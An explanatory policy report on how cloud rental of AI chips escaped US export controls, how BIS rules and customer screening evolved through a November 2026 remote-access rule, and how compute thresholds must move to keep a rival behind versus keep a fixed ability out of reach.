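# Renting AI chips through the cloud: which goals can export controls and customer screening serve?

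## What does it mean to rent an AI chip, and what can a government control?

An AI chip is a processor built for the calculations used to train and run artificial intelligence models. Analysts often measure computing power in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply it. Many people who use AI chips do not own any, but buy time on them from a cloud provider, a company that rents out the computing power in its data centres over a network. Using a chip this way is called remote access.

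US restrictions on sales of advanced AI chips to China date from 7 October 2022, according to *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls. For about four years, those controls mostly did not cover renting. A BIS rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026. Its stated purpose, in BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to stop buyers from getting round the chip restrictions through data centres in third countries. How much such a rule can achieve depends on whether the aim is to keep a rival some distance behind the best current AI or to keep certain actors from ever gaining a particular dangerous ability.

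### From sign-up to finished job

When a small company wants to adapt a language model to legal documents in its own language, an employee can open a cloud account, enter payment details and pick a machine from a menu, such as a server with eight H100 chips. Nobody at the provider has to be involved. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), the US standards institute's reference text, lists this self-service first among the defining features of a cloud. The customer may be able to choose the country or data centre, but generally doesn't know the machine's exact location.

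The company then sends its documents and program code over the network. When the chips have adapted the model, the company either downloads it as a file or leaves it on the provider's machines and receives only its answers. The chips never move. When the job ends, the customer gives up the server, and another customer can use it soon afterwards. Providers bill by the chip-hour, which is one chip used for one hour. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point out that anyone can convert chip-hours into a total of arithmetic performed. The provider therefore knows how much computing each account has used, even if it doesn't know what the computing was for.

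Customers can rent at three levels, which differ in how much of the machine the customer runs.

- **Infrastructure as a service (IaaS)** means bare machines. The customer installs whatever it likes, down to the operating system. An AI developer that rents a few thousand chips and trains a model on them with its own software is working at this level.
- **Platform as a service (PaaS)** means a managed environment. The provider runs the servers and supplies the tools; the customer brings its data and programs. A managed training service, to which a customer uploads examples and from which it gets an adapted model, belongs here.
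- **Software as a service (SaaS)** means a finished product. Someone who types a question into ChatGPT, or whose program sends the question automatically, is using the provider's chips too, but controls little beyond a few settings.

Customers can often run the same job at different levels of cloud service, so a law that covered only bare machines would miss a customer who trained the same model on a managed platform. The think tank IAPS raises this problem in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief on a bill about rented chips.

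### Three kinds of job

A model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. During training, a computer repeatedly runs data through the model and adjusts the parameters so that the model learns from the data. Most of a language model's training happens in a long first stage called pre-training, which uses huge quantities of text. A later stage, reinforcement learning, teaches the model skills such as writing code, solving science problems and behaving as a helpful assistant, according to Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

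Fine-tuning is a small amount of further training on an existing model. People other than the original developer can do it, since some developers publish "open-weight" models whose parameters anyone can download. Inference is running a model to get answers, without changing its parameters.

The common unit for the size of a training run is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one A100, the H100's predecessor, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at its full speed of 312 trillion operations a second. Multiplying that figure by the number of chips gives the size of a week-long run. In practice chips fall well short of full speed, partly because they spend time waiting for data and for one another. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports 39 to 42 per cent of full speed on fairly small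 models.

Training a frontier system, meaning one of the most capable at a given moment, takes around 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest known training run, according to the research institute Epoch AI, is xAI's Grok 4, at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Anthropic said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that set new performance records, had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026).

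A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 32,000 H100s for three months. *It's All Training* (2026) gives an H100's top speed as 989.4 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, one chip performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days. A run the size of Grok 4's would need about 160,000 chips for the same period. The 40 per cent is an assumption carried over from much smaller models, and if the true figure were 20 per cent, the number of chips would double. A developer could use fewer chips for longer, but Epoch AI puts the longest worthwhile run at about nine months because hardware and methods improve so quickly. Even over nine months, 10²⁶ FLOP would require around 11,000 H100s.

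Fine-tuning takes far less computing than pre-training. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that it usually takes about 1 per cent as much, with one large case near 14 per cent. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model that cost about €500,000 to train, at an assumed €2 per chip-hour. Pre-training took about 235,000 hours on A100s, and all the fine-tuning and other late-stage work took about 4,000. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists roughly 17,200 chip-hours of fine-tuning on Nvidia's H200, and 763 for the reinforcement-learning run behind the released version. These counts leave out failed attempts and experiments, so the projects used more in total.

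The amount of chip time needed for inference depends on the task. A short answer takes seconds. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a much more laborious test, in which an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, worked on its own to build functioning attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser. Each attack cost about $1,000. If all of that went on chips at the €2 rate above, $1,000 would pay for 400 to 500 chip-hours, or fewer on newer, more expensive hardware.

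The table compares these jobs. The chips are from different generations and the conversions in the last column are approximate, but the jobs differ in size by far too much for this to change which are larger.

| Job | Chip-hours | Roughly the same as |
|---|---|---|
| Training run of 10²⁶ FLOP | 70 million (H100) | 32,000 chips for 90 days |
| Pre-training in *EngGPT2* | 235,000 (A100) | up to 512 chips over 23 days |
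| Fine-tuning in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* | 17,200 (H200) | 64 chips for 11 days |
| Reinforcement-learning run for the same model | 763 (H200) | 8 chips for 4 days |
| One Firefox attack by GLM 5.3 | 400 to 500 at most | 8 chips for 2 to 3 days |

The top row and the fine-tuning row differ by a factor of about 4,000. Either of the last two jobs would fit on the single server that the small company chose.

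Inference uses a lot of computing power in total because so many people use the models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and one estimate quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* is that 44 per cent of the company's computing power goes to inference. A large bill for chip-hours can therefore come from running a popular product, without any training.

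### How the export rules measure a chip

FLOP count work done, as kilometres count distance covered. To decide which chips to control, the US export rules need something more like a speed, and they use total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

The H100's TPP is about 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800, where 16 is the precision of the arithmetic in bits. Many chips run faster at lower precision. Multiplying by the number of bits keeps them from scoring higher just for that, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long has the same TPP.

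TPP can also be added up across a data centre. The November 2026 rule sets a threshold of 12,000,000 for this total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s. But a limit on speed only loosely limits work, because it leaves out time. At 40 per cent of full speed, 760 H100s would need a year to perform a little under 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a tenth of the training run in the table's first row. The same chips could do the fine-tuning job in the third row in about a day, even allowing for the H100's lower speed.

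### Licences, lists and customers

An export control usually requires the exporter to apply to BIS for a licence before shipping a controlled item. BIS may grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions. Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on several facts about it.

Whether an export needs a licence depends on the item, its destination and the buyer's parent company. BIS keeps a list of controlled goods, software and technology, each with a classification number and technical specifications; advanced AI chips come under number 3A090. The strictest rules apply to a group of countries under US arms embargoes, including China. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026) explains that, under a requirement dating from November 2023, a subsidiary of a Chinese company needs a licence for these chips even if it operates in another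 country. BIS restated this in May 2026 after some confusion in the industry.

BIS can also restrict specific companies by putting them on its Entity List. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* reports that after BIS listed two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, any factory making chips for them needed a licence before it could deliver. Finally, controls can depend on end use, the purpose the item will serve, so a chip that needs no licence for one purpose may need one for another. These controls often depend on what the exporter knows. The November 2026 rule, for example, applies where the exporter has "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data centre providing large amounts of computing to Chinese-headquartered companies.

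A government can change how it grants export licences without changing the list of controlled items. In January 2026, BIS moved licence applications for some chips bound for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). One condition is that the recipient must run rigorous "Know Your Customer" checks to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

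Banks developed know-your-customer (KYC) screening to verify who their clients are before doing business with them. For a cloud provider, it means finding out who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the chips for. Self-service sign-up requires much less, and a name and a working payment card don't reveal a parent company in another country. When Egan and Heim wrote in 2023, US cloud providers had no duty to verify their customers' identities before giving them access to advanced AI chips. Egan and Heim proposed such a duty for customers whose computing passed a threshold. Providers would also keep records, look out for fraud and report high-risk customers to the government. Egan and Heim set the threshold high so that these rules would apply only to frontier training.

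Their case rested partly on the difference between selling a chip and renting it out. Once a chip is sold abroad, the United States cannot take it back or control its use, and the owner can combine chips from many harmless-looking purchases into a powerful cluster. A rented chip supplies computing power only while the provider allows it. The provider can see how much computing power each customer uses and can cut off access in the middle of a job.

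US law restricted the export of chips more than their rental, although that comparison suggests renting should be easier to govern. The American definition of "export" dates from a time of physical shipments, and in a series of opinions from 2009 onwards, BIS declined to treat a provider of computing power as the exporter of what its customers did with it. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), a customer in China whom the rules barred from receiving an advanced chip could therefore generally still use the same chip over the internet, in a data centre in the United States or in a third country where the chip needed no licence.

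## What is the difference between staying ahead and keeping an ability out of reach?

A government that restricts rented chips may want to keep a rival country's best models a year behind its own. Or it may want to prevent any terrorist group from ever getting a model that can guide a novice through making a bioweapon. These goals need different rules because the best models have tended to take more computing to train each year, while training a model with any particular ability takes less.

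In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the two aims "frontier targets" and "fixed-capability targets". A frontier target concerns distance from the best current AI, so what it covers changes whenever the best models improve. A fixed-capability target concerns one ability, which stays the same as the frontier advances.

### Why controls on a fixed ability wear out

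Toner was replying to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had proposed a "nonproliferation" strategy for AI. Under it, governments would track advanced chips, developers would guard their models' parameters, and technical safeguards would make the models less useful to attackers. Toner agrees that AI may make it much easier to attack critical infrastructure or release a new pathogen, and that a single attack could be catastrophic. But she rejects the aim of denying access indefinitely.

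She argues that training the best model keeps getting more expensive, but once somebody has reached a given level of performance, the cost of matching it drops steeply. A rule about the largest training runs can therefore keep covering the most advanced models while the ability that alarmed the government a few years earlier becomes available on cheaper and far more common machines.

Toner asks the reader to imagine that nuclear technology had developed differently, so that a bomb needed less and less uranium and enrichment. At first, inspectors could watch the large uranium stocks and the enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to investigate anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective. Real nuclear technology hasn't developed this way. In AI, she writes, something that needed a world-class computing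 cluster can often run on a gaming chip in a laptop only a couple of years later.

The comparison understates the danger of AI because anyone can copy a published model, whereas each bomb in the imagined world would still need its own uranium. But it also overstates the danger, because a model is not a weapon. Somebody planning a biological attack still needs equipment and DNA, and governments can watch those supplies after the model has spread. Toner herself gives the screening of DNA orders as an example of a useful defence.

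Her "couple of years" may even be an overestimate. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best open-weight models that fit on a consumer graphics chip trailed the frontier by a year or less on several measures. Test scores can overstate small models' abilities, since developers can tune the models to well-known tests, so the real lag may be longer.

Chip controls are therefore much better suited to staying ahead than to keeping an ability out of reach. Toner calls export controls useless for stopping someone from stacking eight chips in a basement. They are a much more realistic way to limit how many organisations can build frontier training clusters, which may contain hundreds of thousands of chips.

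### How an ability can spread while the leader stays ahead

It might seem that if everyone eventually gets an ability, the leaders must be losing their lead. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, show why this doesn't follow. Their model links the money a developer spends on training to the performance it gets:

performance = f_a(f_h(money))

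Here f_h turns money into a number of arithmetic operations, and f_a turns operations into performance, meaning a direct measurement such as how accurately a model classifies images. Better chips improve f_h, and better training methods improve f_a. The same improvement can be described in two ways:

- **The access effect:** a given level of performance costs less. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.
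- **The performance effect:** a given budget buys more performance. A developer that spends the same amount every year still gets a better model every year.

Pilz and colleagues trace how an ability, X, reaches three illustrative actors: a large investor trying to advance the frontier, a mid-sized company and an individual. X appears once a model passes a certain level of performance, and at first nobody can afford to train such a model. As efficiency improves, the large investor gets X first, then the company, and later the individual. By then the large investor has a considerably stronger model on the same budget, so it is still ahead even though all three have X. The stronger model may also have a new dangerous ability that the other two can't reach.

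This basic version wrongly assumes that budgets stay constant, that everybody benefits equally from new methods, and that nobody can use a model trained by someone else. Leaders have raised their spending. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. Leaders also keep many of their methods secret, and both practices make it easier to stay ahead. But X is harder to contain because developers sometimes publish their models' parameters, and spies may steal them. In either case, an individual can get X long before being able to train it.

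Some uses have a performance ceiling, beyond which a better model is hardly more useful. Software has recognised handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a leader in that field can gain almost no further advantage. And some dangerous abilities may never need as much computing power as a frontier model. Pilz and colleagues point to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train. One A100 chip could perform that much arithmetic in about four days at full speed. Similar biological tools might help someone design a weapon, and no threshold based on frontier training would have covered them.

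### How quickly the two sizes drift apart

Suppose that a frontier training run takes F operations today. Let *g* be the factor by which frontier runs grow each year, and *a* the factor by which the computing needed for a fixed ability falls. After *t* years, a new frontier run takes F × gᵗ operations, and a run that merely reproduces today's ability takes F ÷ aᵗ. Dividing the first by the second gives the gap:

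gap after t years = (a × g)ᵗ

Cheaper chips don't appear in this formula because they reduce the cost of both runs equally.

Until recently, reasonable values were 3 for *a* and 4.5 for *g*. The 3 comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, which covered pre-training between 2012 and 2023. For *g*, Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* gave growth of 4 to 5 times a year for frontier runs. With these values, the ratio between the two sizes grows 13.5-fold in one year and about 2,460-fold in three.

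Newer estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts *g* at 5, averaged since 2020. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Ho's best guess for *a* is about 10, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. This estimate now counts the later stages of training as well as pre-training.

| Assumptions | a | g | Gap after 1 year | Gap after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
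| Older estimates | 3 | 4.5 | 13.5-fold | 2,460-fold |
| Latest central estimates | 10 | 5 | 50-fold | 125,000-fold |
| Low end of Ho's range | 2 | 5 | 10-fold | 1,000-fold |
| High end of Ho's range | 50 | 5 | 250-fold | 16 million-fold |
| Ho's best guess, frontier runs stop growing | 10 | 1 | 10-fold | 1,000-fold |

The range is wide because *a* is hard to measure. The usual method is to pick a test score, find the models that reached it with the least training at different dates, and fit a line through them. Often there are only a handful of models to fit. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied this method to models from 2023 to 2025. Its main results were 16-fold and 60-fold a year, depending on the method of averaging across score levels. Estimates for individual levels ran from 2-fold to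 about 30,000-fold. The post's final estimate was 20-fold, with a range of 2 to 200.

Comparing two models gives some support for a high figure. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth as much computing to train, and did better on tests. Critics replied in the comments to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* that newer models may be better tuned to the tests, and that some do much more of their reasoning while answering, which shifts computing from training to use. Yet one of the main critics forecast that reaching a particular score would take nearly 13 times less training compute a year later.

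Catching up is much easier than getting there first, partly because of distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI cites an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the original model's capabilities with about 3 per cent of the training computing. Distillation is possible only after somebody has built the larger model.

The value of *a* may also be lower for small developers. In experiments Ho describes, a modern model design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one in a run of 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. If many improvements work like this, people with only a few chips don't get much of the gain, and using a single value of *a* for all developers overstates how fast they progress.

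The value of *g* is also uncertain because frontier training runs have not grown smoothly. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 took less computing to train than GPT-4.5, and Ho saw little growth in training computing over the year before February 2026, although models kept improving. Radar Digital reported a statement by Anthropic that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which also suggests uneven growth. In a forum note, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) took the statement as bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters, since smaller, unmonitored ones might soon be enough. A reply pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models could have used more, since the statement covered only "most" of its models.

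If frontier runs stop growing, as in the last row of the table, the gap still widens tenfold a year because the cost of matching old abilities keeps falling. The three-year figures shouldn't be taken as forecasts, since an error in either rate compounds, but even the lowest values in the table produce a thousandfold gap.

The same arithmetic gives a rough date for Toner's basement. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP now takes about 32,000 H100s. For eight H100s to match it in the same time, the computing required would have to fall 4,000-fold. That would take 3.6 years if *a* is 10, about 7.5 years if it is 3, and 12 years if it is 2. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has improved 1.49-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, someone who bought newer chips for the same money would get there in about 3.1 years instead of 3.6.

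### Training an ability is not the same as running it

Someone who downloads an open-weight model pays for inference but not for training. The cost of inference is also falling, but at a different rate and for partly different reasons.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, looked for the cheapest way to reach given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. The cost fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a set of PhD-level science questions for about $0.30 a question; less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004. The cost falls 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may briefly charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. Part of the early fall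 would then come from shrinking profit margins, not from a reduction in the computing the task needs.

Other measurements are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year for frontier models. It estimated that better methods accounted for only about a 3-fold fall, after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a price index for the whole market and found that prices adjusted for quality fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. Zhu also found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models use more text to reach an answer, which cancelled out the lower price per unit of text.

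These results measure partly different things. Zhu's figures show what buyers across the market pay, and many of those buyers move to more demanding models as they appear. A person who wants one dangerous ability can stay with the cheapest model that has it, so Roodman and Bye's measure is more relevant to a fixed-capability goal. But their tests don't include hacking or biology, where the rate could be different.

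Even a slow decline in cost may be enough. The Firefox attacks that Bogaart and colleagues describe cost $1,000 each. A year later, each would cost about $77 if costs fell 13-fold, or about $210 at the slower 4.7-fold rate. Even $1,000 would deter few serious criminals. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argues more generally that running costs are small beside many attackers' budgets, so it matters more whether a model can do the task at all.

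### Which way a threshold has to move

Many proposed rules apply only above a certain amount of computing. That threshold has to move over time, and whether it should rise or fall depends on the goal.

To keep a particular ability out of reach, the threshold must fall by a factor of *a* each year, because that is how quickly the necessary training run shrinks. To keep a rival a year behind, the government must stop it from training last year's best model. Last year's frontier run was smaller than this year's by a factor of *g*, and reproducing its result now takes less computing by a further factor of *a*. The rival's largest run must therefore stay below

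this year's frontier run ÷ (a × g)

On the latest central estimates, that is one-fiftieth of the frontier run. The limit grows with the frontier run, fivefold a year. The table starts from a frontier run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Year | Frontier run | Limit that keeps a rival one year behind | Limit that keeps the year-0 ability out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
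| 2 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 5 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10²⁸ | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 10²³ |

A limit fixed at 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in year 0 would at first serve both goals. After about 1.7 years, the year-0 ability would take less computing than the limit allows, so the limit would no longer keep it out of reach. By year 3, the limit would be 125 times stricter than necessary to keep the rival a year behind. It would still hold the rival back, but it would also catch more and more ordinary customers, who would all need screening. The November 2026 rule's threshold of 12,000,000 TPP is also fixed.

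If frontier training runs stopped growing, a limit meant to keep a country ahead could stay where it was, but a limit meant to keep a fixed ability out of reach would still have to fall.

A longer lead is also much harder to enforce than a short one. To keep a rival two years behind, the government has to divide the size of the frontier training run by *a* × *g* twice, or by 2,500 in total. If the frontier run uses 10²⁶ FLOP, the rival's limit is 4 × 10²² FLOP. That is less than half the pre-training compute in *EngGPT2*, a project that cost about €500,000 in all. With the older estimates of *a* and *g*, the limit would be about 14 times higher. It could also be higher because a rival may be slower to learn the leaders' methods, but a rival with access to published models or stolen parameters could get around any limit on training.

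Lowering the threshold delays the day when an unmonitored customer can train a fixed ability. A tenfold cut adds one year if *a* is 10, or about two years if *a* is 3. Toner supports limited delays of this kind because they lengthen what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time society has to prepare its defences. She also finds that many people who argue for nonproliferation say, when pressed, that they want only a delay of a year or two.

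### Cases that are harder to sort

A rival's army may need only last year's model. If it wants drones that can recognise vehicles, and last year's model already does this reliably, staying a year ahead would not deny it that ability. The goal here is to keep a fixed capability out of reach, even though the rival is a state and the concern is military, so the threshold would have to fall.

Other military uses depend on being better than an opponent. Pilz and colleagues give civilian examples, such as automated trading, in which even a small advantage can bring large rewards because one side gains what the other loses. Hacking a defended network is somewhat similar. An attacker with last year's model may fail against a defender with this year's, so a lead is worth keeping. "Military use" is therefore too broad a category for a government to use in choosing a threshold. The government has to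 ask whether a particular system works once it is good enough, or only while it is better than the other side's.

A government may also care about how many copies of a model a rival can run, for instance to automate research or operate thousands of hacking agents at once. This goal is relative too, but it concerns quantity, so a limit on the size of training runs doesn't address it. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has been installed in the United States since 2022, and about 10 per cent in China. If both countries ran equally efficient models, the United States could run about seven times as many copies. More efficient models would let both countries run more copies without changing that ratio. The figures are based on where chips are installed, so chips that Chinese companies rent abroad would add to China's effective share.

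Any cap meant to preserve such a ratio would have to rise as the world's computing power grows. It would also have to measure more than arithmetic operations. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, so a count of operations would have missed much of the increase. Because running many copies of a model doesn't require one enormous job, a rival could also spread the work over many modest rentals, which only a total across all providers would reveal.

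The most direct objection to the distinction is that only the frontier matters, because defenders with the best models can always protect everyone against attackers with older ones. In a footnote, Toner accepts that this can work to some extent in some cases, for example if defenders use a newer model to find software flaws before attackers can exploit them with an older one. But she regards it as one part of preparing for an ability to spread, not as a reason to make nonproliferation the overall aim.

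How well staying ahead works varies by field. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker model. Defenders may also need permission to act, for example to access sensitive networks. Near a performance ceiling, the better model has little advantage, though its owner may be able to run more copies.

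The Firefox test also shows that users can remain exposed after defenders have found and fixed a flaw, because the fix has not yet been installed on their machines. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the open-weight model in the test worked backwards from repairs that had not yet reached users, so it did not have to discover unknown flaws. A stronger model in the defenders' hands would help those users only if it also shortened the wait for installation.

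## Why did export controls miss rented chips, and how much was rented?

BIS decided in 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, long before developers trained AI models on thousands of rented chips. It kept that position after restricting chip sales to China. Nobody has a reliable count of how many chips Chinese companies then rented. One estimate, based on press reports, is 670,000 H100-equivalents, about two-fifths of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

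### What BIS decided in 2009, 2011 and 2014

In October 2008, a company asked BIS whether cloud computing came under the Export Administration Regulations, the US rules on exports of civilian goods with possible military uses. In the service it described, customers stored data or ran programs on the provider's machines, and the provider did not see the programs.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) replied on 13 January 2009 that supplying computing capacity was not subject to the regulations, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

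A customer abroad can run a job on American servers and download the output, such as simulation results or a finished AI model, without anybody having exported it in the legal sense. The regulations define an exporter as a person in the United States who has the main interest in the transaction and controls the sending. BIS reasoned that the provider isn't the exporter, because the customer gets the main benefit from the output. The customer isn't the exporter either, because the customer is abroad.

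BIS also told the company that it didn't have to ask about its customers' nationality. The light sign-up checks that Egan and Heim later criticised come partly from this advice.

The 2009 opinion had limits. A provider that sent its customers controlled software or unpublished technical instructions would still be exporting them. One prohibition covered services as well as goods. It barred Americans from knowingly helping with missile work in certain countries, or with chemical or biological weapons anywhere. "Knowledge" included being aware of a high probability that they were helping with such work, but a provider that can't see what its customers are running will seldom be aware of even that.

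The regulations already contained one restriction on remote use. Companies could export some powerful computers without a licence if they kept nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using them, in person or over a network. BIS decided that this restriction didn't apply to a cloud in which a job might run on any of many machines and nobody could tell which. That reasoning fits a modern AI cluster much less well than a shared pool of servers, because a single customer may reserve known machines in the cluster for years.

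The second opinion, which DeButts (2014) dates to 11 January 2011, concerned the provider's own staff. Under US law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's country. A provider might therefore have needed licences for foreign IT administrators who could come across customers' controlled files. Davis Wright Tremaine (2013), a US law firm, told its clients that BIS had concluded the provider didn't need them. According to the National Law Review's *Cloud-Based Export Compliance* (2014), BIS reasoned that a provider that isn't the exporter of its customers' data can't make a deemed export of it.

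The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the argument to software in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* of 13 November 2014. A company wanted to let foreign customers use programs on its servers without downloading them. BIS found that this would not export the software, because customers send in data and get processed data back. It acknowledged that some technology might be exported in the process. Foreign governments could use certain encryption programs this way without the licence that a download might require.

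### How the chip controls inherited this reading

The October 2022 controls applied to advanced computing chips, computers containing them and related items, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's summary. Once the chips had lawfully reached a data centre, the rules placed few restrictions on who could log in, as the law firm Wiley confirms in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

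Suppose a company in Shanghai wanted a thousand of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. It couldn't import them into China, and its subsidiary in Malaysia couldn't buy them without a licence because the parent company is Chinese. But an independent Malaysian company could buy the chips, install them in the same building the subsidiary would have used, and rent all thousand to the company in Shanghai. The Shanghai company would use the chips for the same work as if its subsidiary had bought them, but the Malaysian company would own them.

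BIS might have been able to treat AI clusters differently. Its 2009 letter answered one company's questions, and BIS warned in it that different facts could lead to different obligations. However, the letter's main argument, that the customer receives nothing controlled, applies however many chips the customer rents. According to IAPS, BIS still doesn't read its powers as covering cloud services, so the think tank supports the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would explicitly grant that power. The November 2026 rule avoids the problem by requiring a licence for the chips before they reach the data centre.

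### The exceptions before November 2026

On 13 May 2025, BIS published a policy statement that applied its existing weapons and military-intelligence controls to AI training. An exporter might need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign cloud provider if it knew that the provider would use them to train models for a company headquartered in China or another embargoed country, and that the models would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS also warned Americans against knowingly supporting such training.

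It did not restrict ordinary commercial training. It was also hard to apply to general-purpose models, because the same language model can answer customers' questions for a shop and sort intercepted messages for an intelligence agency. When a cloud provider rents out the chips, it may have no evidence of the intelligence use, and the customer may not have planned it yet.

The January 2026 licensing policy was stricter in one respect, since it required recipients of certain chips in China to screen their remote users. But it applied only to chips that BIS had licensed for China, so it had no effect on a cluster in Malaysia.

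The government also applied the military-intelligence controls to AI models themselves. IAPS describes a letter in which the Commerce Secretary told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign nationals anywhere. The letter defined an export as sending or taking the model out of the United States. It is unclear whether that includes answering a foreign customer's questions, and under BIS's 2014 reasoning it would not. Anthropic nevertheless shut off access to the models, so IAPS infers that the company took the letter to cover remote use.

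### Estimating the size of the trade

The estimate that IAPS cites comes from *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King 2026). Cloud providers don't publish how much computing they rent to Chinese companies, and as far as King knows, they don't tell the US government either. King therefore estimated a lower bound of 670,000 H100-equivalents and an upper bound of about 9 million.

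The lower figure comes from adding up rentals that journalists and companies have reported. For the upper figure, King started with Epoch AI's estimates of all advanced AI chips sold and subtracted those that Chinese companies could not be renting.

| Step in King's upper estimate | H100-equivalents left |
|---|---|
| Chips sold from 2022 to the end of 2025 | 20 million |
| Remove sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips | 16 million |
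| Remove chips that cloud providers set aside for US frontier developers | 11 million |
| Sort through the remaining, mostly unnamed buyers | 9 million |

The result is the size of the rental market. Chinese companies could be using all of it only if every other customer in the world, including banks, universities and drug companies, were using none, so the upper figure is very weak evidence of Chinese demand. King's calculation also mixes dates slightly, because the sales end in 2025 but the deduction for frontier developers includes data centres that opened as late as May 2026.

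King thinks the true number is probably near 670,000, if the reports are accurate. IAPS calls this the minimum that China is reportedly using. The figure leaves out private deals that no journalist discovered, so the true number could be higher. But press reports often describe clusters that a company only plans to build, and King writes of capacity that China "is renting, or will be renting" in Malaysia. If some of those chips aren't running yet, actual use could be below 670,000. King also quotes a separate simulation by analysts at the newsletter ChinaTalk, which estimated about 1 million.

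IAPS says that the lower figure would raise China's access to advanced AI computing by about 60 per cent. Dividing 670,000 by 0.6 shows that this assumes China has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents of its own. Other estimates of China's stock are higher:

- Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) implies nearly 1.2 million from lawful purchases and Chinese production up to the end of 2025, but about 2 million once smuggled chips are included. Measured against the larger total, the rented chips would add about a third.
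- ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates 2.8 million from the demand side, by asking how much computing China's AI industry needs. The rented chips would equal about a quarter of that.

So the 60 per cent seems to be how much rented chips add to what China makes or lawfully buys. Rented chips would be a lower percentage of the computing Chinese developers have from all sources. The estimates also cover somewhat different periods.

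Even the lower figure, 670,000 H100s, could in principle support about 20 three-month training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once. In practice, the chips are spread over many sites and owners, and many are used to run models for users instead of training them. The number of chips in large clusters matters a great deal for keeping a rival behind, but neither of King's bounds measures it.

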